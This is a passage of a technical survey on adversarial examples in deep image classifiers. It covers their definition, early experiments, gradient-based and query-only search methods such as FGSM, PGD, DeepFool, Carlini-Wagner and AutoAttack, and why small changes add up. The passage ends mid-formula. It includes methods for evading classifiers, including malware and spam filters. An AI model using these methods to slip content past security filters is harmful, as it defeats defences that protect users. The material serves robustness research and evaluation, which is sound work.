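# Adversarial examples in deep networks: how local searches find them and what they do to explained models

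## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model's prediction no longer matches what the input visibly shows. The best-known examples are photographs. A person sees the same dog in the original and the changed copy, but an image-recognition network labels the original "dog" and the copy something else. Researchers study adversarial examples because spammers and malware authors want to evade classifiers, and because the examples point to differences between how networks and people recognise things. Adversarial examples also matter for attempts to explain a network's predictions, because most explanation methods use the same gradients that a search for adversarial examples follows.

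### The first experiments on deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started with photographs that AlexNet, a deep network for sorting images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, classified correctly. For each photograph, they used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make AlexNet assign a label they had chosen. AlexNet labelled every changed copy in the published sample "ostrich, Struthio camelus", although the photographs showed different things. The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0065. This is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The examples were chosen at random and not filtered afterwards, so the results are unlikely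 to be lucky finds.

Searched perturbations did far more damage than random noise on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. One network, with two hidden layers of 200 units each, misclassified only 1.54% of the unaltered test digits. Searched perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 cut its accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times as strong, made the digits hardly readable to a person but still left an accuracy of 51%. The particular combination of pixel changes therefore matters far more than their size. The failure does not require depth either, since a linear classifier with no hidden layer fell to 0% at about the same distortion, 0.062, although its initial test error was higher, at 7.4%.

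Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that some examples also fooled networks trained on other data. This tendency is called *transfer*, and it comes from the features that networks learn. The group split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and tested each network on the adversarial examples made for the others. Examples with the smallest distortion that fooled their own target rarely fooled a network trained on the other half. Examples made for one of the first-half networks caused 5.9% errors in the second-half network, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about equal strength. When the group scaled the same perturbations up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The paper's summary that a "relatively large fraction" of examples carries over to a disjoint training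 set fits the enlarged perturbations much better than the minimal ones.

### The basic terms

A network takes its input as a list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. For an MNIST digit there are 784 of them, one brightness value for each of 28 × 28 pixels. A *classifier* is a function that turns such a list into one label from a fixed set. To get there, the network computes a *class score* $s_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and the label is the class with the highest score:

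$$C(x) = \arg\max_k s_k(x)$$

Papers often call these scores logits. A final step, softmax, usually converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities. Softmax doesn't change the ranking of the classes.

A *decision function* maps an input to a score whose value or sign determines the prediction. With two classes, the classifier uses a single function $f$ and returns one class if $f(x) \ge 0$ and the other if $f(x) < 0$. With more classes, each class has its own decision function, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the score of the predicted class $c$ minus the score of the runner-up, $m(x) = s_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} s_j(x)$, so a photograph that scores 7 for dog, 5 for wolf and −2 for ostrich has a margin of 2. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another,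 which is where $f(x) = 0$ with two classes and $m(x) = 0$ with more.

The *input gradient* lists the rate at which a score changes as each input value changes, $\nabla f(x) = (\partial f/\partial x_1, \dots, \partial f/\partial x_d)$. If the entry for a pixel is 3, raising that pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. This estimate is accurate only if the function's slope stays nearly constant over that change. In many image networks, the slope changes because of *ReLU units*. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero: $\max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$. A network of these units is piecewise linear, meaning it is exactly linear within each of very many regions of the input space.

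A norm measures the size of a change $\delta = x' - x$. The *L2 norm* is straight-line distance, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The *L-infinity norm* is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms, but shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 has size 0.1 in L-infinity and 2.8 in L2. (The distortion of the 2013 experiments is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so 0.06 on MNIST is an L2 distance of about 1.7.) The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest change allowed, $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the norm is as much a part of the definition as the number, because a budget of 0.1 is large in one norm and tiny in another.

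*SDM* (2026) gives the usual formal definition. An adversarial example for an input $x$ with true label $y$ is an $x'$ with $C(x') \neq y$ and $\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $p$ names the norm. This definition allows any wrong label, so an attack that looks for such an $x'$ is *untargeted*. The ostrich images came from a *targeted* attack, which aims at a particular wrong label.

### The same idea in computer security

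Szegedy and colleagues came to the subject by studying deep networks, and a computer security group reached it independently in the same year. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked classifiers whose decision function is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Their attacker starts from a malicious input and follows the function's gradient downhill while staying within a set distance of the start. It goes far enough below zero that a slightly stricter threshold would still not catch the input.

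Their main test was malware in PDF files. The inputs were keyword counts, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them tends to corrupt the document. A linear support vector machine, whose decision function is a weighted sum and so has the same gradient everywhere, missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. An attacker without access to the trained classifier did nearly as well by training a stand-in on 100 files. The search often failed against small neural networks because their decision function was nearly flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so for many files the descent could not start, which made these networks seem much harder to evade. When the group added a term that pulled the search towards typical legitimate files, evasion succeeded significantly more often.

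*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces attacks of this kind to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping the message readable.

Biggio and colleagues also altered an image of a handwritten 3 to make a classifier label it "7". Plain descent produced an image that only weakly resembled a 7, but the classifier labelled it "7". With the added pull towards real sevens, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. Whether "7" is the wrong label for the second image depends on what a person sees in it.

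### When a prediction stops matching the observed pattern

The *observed pattern* is what a person sees in the input, such as the dog in a photograph. A prediction stops matching it when the network's label for the changed image differs from the label a person would give that image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) represents the person by a labelling oracle $O$, which assigns every input its true class, or a "garbage class" if the input shows nothing nameable. The broadest form of the definition is then $C(x') \neq O(x')$. This is hard to apply because a person has to label every $x'$, which is slow and expensive (*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, 2018). Researchers therefore choose a budget ε small enough that the change should not alter the true class, and use the original's label for the changed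 copy.

Papers differ in which labels they compare. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes three tests: whether the prediction changed, whether the new prediction differs from the true label of the original input, and whether it differs from the true label of the changed input. The tests agree when the network classified the original correctly and the change did not alter the true class. They can disagree near the border between two true classes. If a small change really turns a 3 into a 5, a perfect classifier changes its answer too. The first two tests count that as an adversarial example even though the new answer is correct, and only the third does not.

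Such cases are easy to construct. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. At an L-infinity budget of 0.4, which some work on MNIST defences uses, their handmade changes led human labellers to switch to another digit in 88% of cases, and an automated method did so in 37%. For photographs, they show a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, next to random noise of the same size. A better norm would not solve the problem in general, because a distance that always placed inputs of the same class nearer than inputs of another class would allow perfect classification by comparison with labelled examples. Finding that distance is therefore as hard as the original task. Carlini and Wagner (2016) also concede, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, that no distance measure captures human similarity perfectly. A norm is a safe stand-in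 for human similarity when changes are as faint as those in the ostrich images, but it becomes doubtful as the budget grows.

Another objection is that if disagreement with people defined an adversarial example, nobody could ever make one for people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) raise it in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, and their experiment came close to producing such examples. They showed 38 subjects images for about 63 milliseconds each, with perturbations of up to 40 brightness steps out of 255, and found that perturbations that fooled several networks also shifted the subjects' answers. They had kept the changes small enough that a viewer without a time limit would still name the right class. The objection can therefore be met by defining adversarial examples by the judgment of a person who has time to look.

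The change does not have to be invisible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition in the literature and adopted a wide one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. For example, someone streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter can visibly crop the picture, since viewers only want to follow the fight. *SCOOTER* (2025) replaces the norm limit with human judgement. Annotators must give the original and changed images the same label, and must not recognise the changed image as modified when they see it alone.

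### Neighbouring failures

Every classifier makes mistakes on unaltered inputs. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attacker who accepts any wrong label doesn't need to change the other 20% of inputs at all. Counting those inputs as adversarial examples would mix up accuracy and robustness, so *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats the concept as meaningful only when the network classified the unchanged image correctly.

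A change in the data distribution is also different from an adversarial example. For example, a diagnostic network may do worse after a hospital buys a new scanner that makes all its images grainier, but nobody chose the graininess to make the network fail on a particular image. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, list resilience to drifting data and robustness to adversarial perturbations as separate requirements for a system in practical use.

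*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes the failure most often confused with adversarial examples. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates images and keeps those with the highest scores, to make pictures that mean nothing to a person. In fewer than 50 rounds, the algorithm produced patterns that an MNIST network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. It was less successful on ImageNet, where images resembling television static reached 99% confidence for only 45 classes, even after 20,000 rounds, while images with regular, repeating shapes reached a median confidence of 88% across all classes after 5,000. These pictures contain no observed pattern for the prediction to contradict, and there is no ordinary image from which to measure a budget. They would count as adversarial examples under the broad formula $C(x') \neq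 O(x')$, because the oracle would put them in the garbage class, but the requirement of a small change to an ordinary input excludes them.

### Attribution maps and explained models

An *attribution map* explains a prediction by giving each input value a score for its contribution. For a photograph, the scores can be shown as a heatmap over the pixels. The simplest version that Samek and colleagues describe uses a *root point* $\tilde{x}$, a nearby reference input at which the decision function is zero. Each input value receives the score $R_i = [\nabla f(\tilde{x})]_i \, (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$, and the scores add up approximately to $f(x)$. A value scores high only if it differs from the reference and the function responds to it. In one example, a mixture of concrete had a low predicted strength, which the scores attributed to its low cement content and below-average age, partly offset by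 a high quantity of blast furnace slag.

An *explained model* shows its user the input, the prediction and an explanation together. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, observe that the standard account assumes people judge only the input. A user who also sees the prediction can spot the error when a picture of a dog is labelled "ostrich". The harm then depends on whether she can still correct it, as a driver must when a car's vision system mislabels a traffic sign. She can also compare the explanation with the image, but an attacker can change the explanation too, with or without changing the prediction.

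## How a local search finds one

Researchers usually find adversarial examples with a *local search*, which starts at an ordinary input and moves in small steps until the network's output changes. Most of these searches follow the input gradient, but they differ in their goals and in how they choose each step.

### Two forms of the problem

A search can look for the smallest change that switches the class. For a target label $t$ and an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the problem is

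$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

An untargeted attack instead requires $C(x+\delta) \neq C(x)$. The size of the smallest such $\delta$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different label.

A search can also fix the budget and look for the change that raises the network's *loss* the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

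The loss measures how badly the class scores fit the true label $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the true class. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

A higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. In a ten-class problem, a model can label an input correctly when it gives the true class a probability of 0.3 (a loss of 1.2), if every other class is less probable, and incorrectly when it gives the true class a probability of 0.45 (a loss of 0.8), if another class is more probable.

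### L-BFGS with a penalty

The condition $C(x+\delta) = t$ is awkward for an optimiser because the label stays constant and then jumps, which leaves no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The loss is measured against the target label, so lowering it pushes the image towards "ostrich". The group used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps every pixel in its valid range. A large constant $c$ leaves the image almost unaltered, so the label stays the same, while a small $c$ produces the target label but changes the image more than necessary. They therefore tried a series of values of $c$ to find the one that gave the target label with the least distortion.

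This procedure would find the smallest change exactly if the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl), but a deep network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation. The procedure is also slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed it on a laptop at more than 4 seconds for an MNIST digit and, for one network, more than 50 seconds for an image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

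### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up the search for the smallest change and looked for the most damaging single step within an L-infinity budget. They replaced the loss with its linear approximation at the input:

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

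No $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size. Each term of the sum is therefore largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size ε and the same sign as the derivative, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

FGSM needs one gradient, which backpropagation computes in a single backward pass. For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, no other change within the allowed size increases the loss more. One such model had a 1.6% error rate at distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

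The method also worked on deeper networks. At the same budget, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the changed MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the changed images at ε = 0.1. One step is often enough because an image has many pixels and their small contributions to the loss add up.

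A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it for MNIST, arguing that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and that people can easily read the changed digits. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was designed for speed and does not aim for the smallest change.

### Projected gradient descent

The linear approximation holds only near the input, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

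$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. With the L-infinity norm, the projection clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. A search can start at a random point inside the budget, and researchers often repeat it from several such points. The repeats are called *restarts*.

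In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested whether the starting point of the search matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off, and its final values were close together, with no outliers. The end points were far apart, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles to each other. The group conjectured that no other gradient-based search would find much higher losses. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist where PGD does not reach.

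### A search worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to search on paper. Its score is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.3)$$

and the class switches when $g$ falls below zero. The input is (0.5, 0.2), where $g = 1$. The budget is 0.3 per coordinate, so $x_1$ can lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and $x_2$ between −0.1 and 0.5. With two classes, raising the loss is the same as lowering $g$, so the search steps against the sign of the gradient of $g$.

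At the input, the second ReLU unit outputs zero because 0.2 − 0.3 is negative. The gradient is (2, 0), so the search lowers $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ unchanged. A full step of 0.3 leads to (0.2, 0.2), where $g = 0.4$. $x_1$ has reached its limit and the gradient for $x_2$ is still zero, so more steps change nothing and the search fails.

A restart at (0.5, 0.4) succeeds. The second unit is active there, which makes the gradient (2, −3), so the search lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. With steps of 0.15, it proceeds as follows:

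| | Point before clipping | Point after clipping | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.7 |
| Step 1 | (0.35, 0.55) | (0.35, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | (0.2, 0.65) | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.2 |

The last point has the other class, and neither coordinate differs from the original by more than 0.3.

Every start with $x_2$ above 0.3 leads to the same corner if the search takes enough steps. These starts make up a third of the allowed square, so the probability that every random restart fails is about 30% with three restarts and about 2% with ten. Random sampling without a gradient would do much worse, since $g$ is negative in less than 1% of the square.

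### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues returned to the smallest-change form, without a target label. If the decision function is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, a formula gives the shortest route to the boundary in the L2 norm:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

DeepFool applies this formula to a network by using the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ in place of $w$. It takes the step, computes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the predicted class changes. The steps often end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each competing class $k$ as $|s_k - s_c| / \|\nabla s_k - \nabla s_c\|_2$, where $c$ is the original class, and steps towards the nearest boundary.

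DeepFool's changes were much smaller than those of FGSM. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, the L2 norm of DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's norm. FGSM needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of the images. DeepFool's changes were also slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS, and it found them far faster.

DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest change, as the two-input network shows. From (0.5, 0.2), the formula gives a step of length 0.5 to (0, 0.2). The score there is zero, and lengthening the step does not make it negative, because the first ReLU unit has switched off. The nearest point where the score changes sign is (0.3, 0.5), 0.36 away, but the gradient at the input does not point towards it.

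### The Carlini-Wagner margin loss

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of a penalty but questioned the choice of loss. Their L2 attack minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta)$, with

$$h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} s_i(x') - s_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With κ = 0, $h$ is the amount by which the target class trails the best other class, and it is zero once the target class leads. The optimiser then only reduces the distance, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. A larger κ produces adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

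To keep pixels valid, the attack writes each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises $w_i$ without constraints. The smallest $c$ that works usually gives the best result, so the attack looks for it in 20 rounds of binary search, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each. Gradient descent may get stuck, so the attack can also start from several random points near the image.

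The choice of loss made a large difference. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 MNIST cases. With randomly chosen targets and the tanh formula, the margin loss, which is a difference between class scores, produced an adversarial example every time. The same difference computed from softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. Softmax is almost flat when a network is confident, so the gradient is very small at the start of the search. For one of the other losses, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is then far too large near the end, where the optimiser moves towards the target class and does little to keep the distance small.

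In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner's attack made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify images after changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Rounding pixels to whole brightness steps can erase changes this small. They therefore rounded every image before counting a success, and where rounding weakened an attack, they adjusted pixels one at a time to restore it.

### AutoAttack

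A network's resistance to these attacks is usually measured by its *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after the strongest available search within the budget. The result depends on how well the search is tuned. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes many inflated results to standard PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all class scores by a large constant has this effect on correctly classified inputs without changing any prediction.

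Croce and Hein addressed both problems. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. Their new loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$:

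$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\frac{s_y - \max_{i \neq y} s_i}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves this ratio unchanged. Across 43 models, the new loss mattered more than the new step rule. Average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with the new loss. Replacing the best version of ordinary PGD with Auto-PGD lowered the average by less than two points with either loss.

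AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change by linearising the decision boundary, much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack, a random search that does not use gradients.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the result doesn't depend on any one method working. On one CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy of 79.28% on unchanged images, FAB found no adversarial examples. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Together, the four attacks reduced it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% the model's developers had reported.

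### Searches that only query outputs

An attacker who cannot see inside a model cannot compute its gradient, but can estimate it if the model returns scores. An early method called ZOO slightly changes one pixel value at a time and records how the output changes. At two queries per value, estimating the full gradient for a 299 × 299 colour image would take more than half a million queries.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes a cheaper estimate, which changes all pixels at once with random noise. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) writes it as

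$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2m\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i$$

where each $u_i$ is a random direction and σ sets the size of the nudge. If moving along $u_i$ raises the loss, that direction gets a positive weight, and the average over $m$ directions approximates the gradient. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step.

*Square Attack* (2019) tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake. Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack because it does not rely on gradients, even estimated ones.

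Some models return only a label. The Boundary Attack, which *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes, starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original with random changes. It keeps a change only if the label stays wrong, so every rejected change wastes a query. HopSkipJump wastes fewer queries. As *PopSkipJump* (2021) explains, HopSkipJump uses binary search on the line between the wrongly labelled image and the original to find a point near the decision boundary. It then samples labels around that point to estimate which way the boundary faces, and uses that direction to find a wrongly labelled image closer to the original.

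Labels carry much less information than scores. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the best score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

Discrete text can be searched too, by replacing characters or words instead of shifting values gradually.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

Anyone can verify an adversarial example by running the network on it once. A failed search shows only that a particular procedure, with particular settings, did not find one. In the two-input network, the search from the original input stopped at $g = 0.4$, although a point within the budget had $g = -0.2$.

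Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because it counts every input on which the search failed as robust, including those with adversarial examples that the search missed. Adding a better search can lower the figure but never raise it.

The bound has often been loose. Defensive distillation, a training method that uses one network's softened outputs as labels for a second network, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image they tried. Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 published models with AutoAttack and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a PGD search with 180 restarts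 that used far more computation.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no change within the budget switches the class. Such proofs are much harder to obtain than attacks, but one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison had one. The proof covered 93.32% of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so only 64 images remain undecided. Even for this model, the developers' own attack had missed more than 200 adversarial examples, leaving 96.38% of the images correctly classified.

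### What the path of a search reveals

Robust accuracy records only where a search ended. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examined whether the path adds useful information. The study trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of clothing, in three ways. One version had ordinary training. The other two had adversarial training, which mixes in images that PGD perturbs anew during training, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. PGD with 20 steps and three restarts then gave these accuracies:

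| Training | Unchanged images | Search at ε = 0.1 | Search at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule also recorded one 20-step path for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network, starting from a random point. The published analysis of these paths uses ε = 0.1 and tracks the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the label first became wrong. The cosine is 1 when the gradient keeps its direction and near 0 when it turns by about a right angle.

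The ordinary network's paths clearly differed from those of the other two. Its loss rose sharply, and its label typically became wrong after the first step. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this similarity with the gap of almost 60 points between their robust accuracies, and concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness. However, that gap appears at ε = 0.2, while the curves come from searches at ε = 0.1, where the two accuracies are only 2.3 points apart, so their similarity is unsurprising. The comparison shows that paths recorded at one budget may not reveal a collapse at a larger one.

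The gradient directions provide better evidence for Durgule's main point. At the first step, the average cosine was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the network trained at 0.2, although the two were about equally robust at the budget of the search. The steadiness of the gradient therefore does not indicate how robust a network is. The two-input example shows this too, since the gradient keeps exactly the same direction along the path that fails and the path that succeeds. The loss also levels off along the failed path, so a plateau does not show that the search has found the worst point within the budget.

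Durgule found that the step of first failure separated the networks best. On the network trained at 0.1, the failures were spread over the search, while on the network trained at 0.2, many images survived all 20 steps. This measure is closely related to robust accuracy, which counts the images that never fail. The accuracies in the table imply that about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survived three restarts at ε = 0.1, so the two networks should look more alike on this measure than Durgule's description suggests. Unlike robust accuracy, the step of first failure also shows when the remaining images fail, but the study measured it for only one small architecture on one dataset.

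## Why many small changes add up

A single FGSM step often changes a network's prediction even though it changes each pixel only slightly. Researchers first attributed this to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that linear behaviour is enough if the input has many values, because small changes to each of them add up.

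### The linear account

A linear score is a weighted sum of the input values, $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, so a change $\delta$ to the input adds $w \cdot \delta$ to the score. Within an L-infinity budget of ε, the FGSM change raises the score the most:

$$w \cdot \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, d$$

Here $m$ is the average absolute weight and $d$ is the number of input values. The L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so it stays the same for larger inputs. The effect on the score, however, grows in proportion to $d$.

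A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has $d$ = 150,528 values. Suppose the average absolute weight $m$ is 0.01 and every value changes by one brightness step, $\varepsilon$ = 1/255. If all the changes follow the signs of the weights, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. Their total effect averages zero, with a typical size of $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. When all weights have the same absolute value, this equals $\varepsilon\, m \sqrt{d}$, or about 0.015 here. Changes that follow the signs of the weights therefore move the score √150,528, or about 388, times as far as random changes of the same size. Unequal weights reduce this ratio, to about 310 if they follow a normal distribution with mean zero.

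For an MNIST digit, which has 784 values, the factor is at most 28. This is consistent with early experiments in which noise about sixteen times as strong as the perturbations found by search did less damage.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than one brightness step, so a classifier should not treat two images differently when every pixel agrees to within that precision. A linear classifier's score can still change, because it includes all of these small differences. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the practice of hiding messages, for example in pictures), because a faint pattern that matches the weights can outweigh a much stronger signal that does not.

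The argument extends to deep networks if these are close enough to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers design ReLU and maxout units to behave almost linearly because this makes networks easier to train, and that they tune older sigmoid networks to stay mostly in their near-linear range. They then used FGSM to test whether a perturbation computed for a linear function also damages a network:

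| Model and data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On ImageNet, a change of 0.007 per value, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. This result shows that the gradient at the original image still points in a useful direction after a long step. It doesn't show that the network is linear along that step, since a curved function can also end up on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

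Another experiment supports the claim that random noise mostly cancels. Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to the digits used to train maxout networks, hoping the networks would learn to tolerate small changes. Networks trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Those trained with noise of exactly ±ε per pixel misclassified 86.2%, and those trained with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. Zero-mean noise doesn't change a linear score on average, so training on it rarely exposes the network to a harmful combination of changes.

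### Random noise and worst-case noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, made the same comparison in the L2 norm, between the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary and the distance to the boundary in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the shortest route runs along the weight vector $w$, as in DeepFool. A random direction in $d$ dimensions is almost at right angles to $w$, so a step in that direction typically changes the score only $1/\sqrt{d}$ times as much as an equal step along $w$. Random noise must therefore be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to reach the boundary.

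They also studied a mixture of the two, in which an attacker searches for the worst change within a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. The projection of $w$ onto this subspace has about $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$, so the required distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as large as the unrestricted minimum, which may still be invisible in a photograph.

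For nonlinear classifiers, the ratio holds if the boundary is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by fitting balls against the boundary between two classes, on both sides and at every point. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits at the worst point, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. If $r$ is the distance from the image to the boundary, their theorem requires

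$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta} \cdot \frac{m}{d}$$

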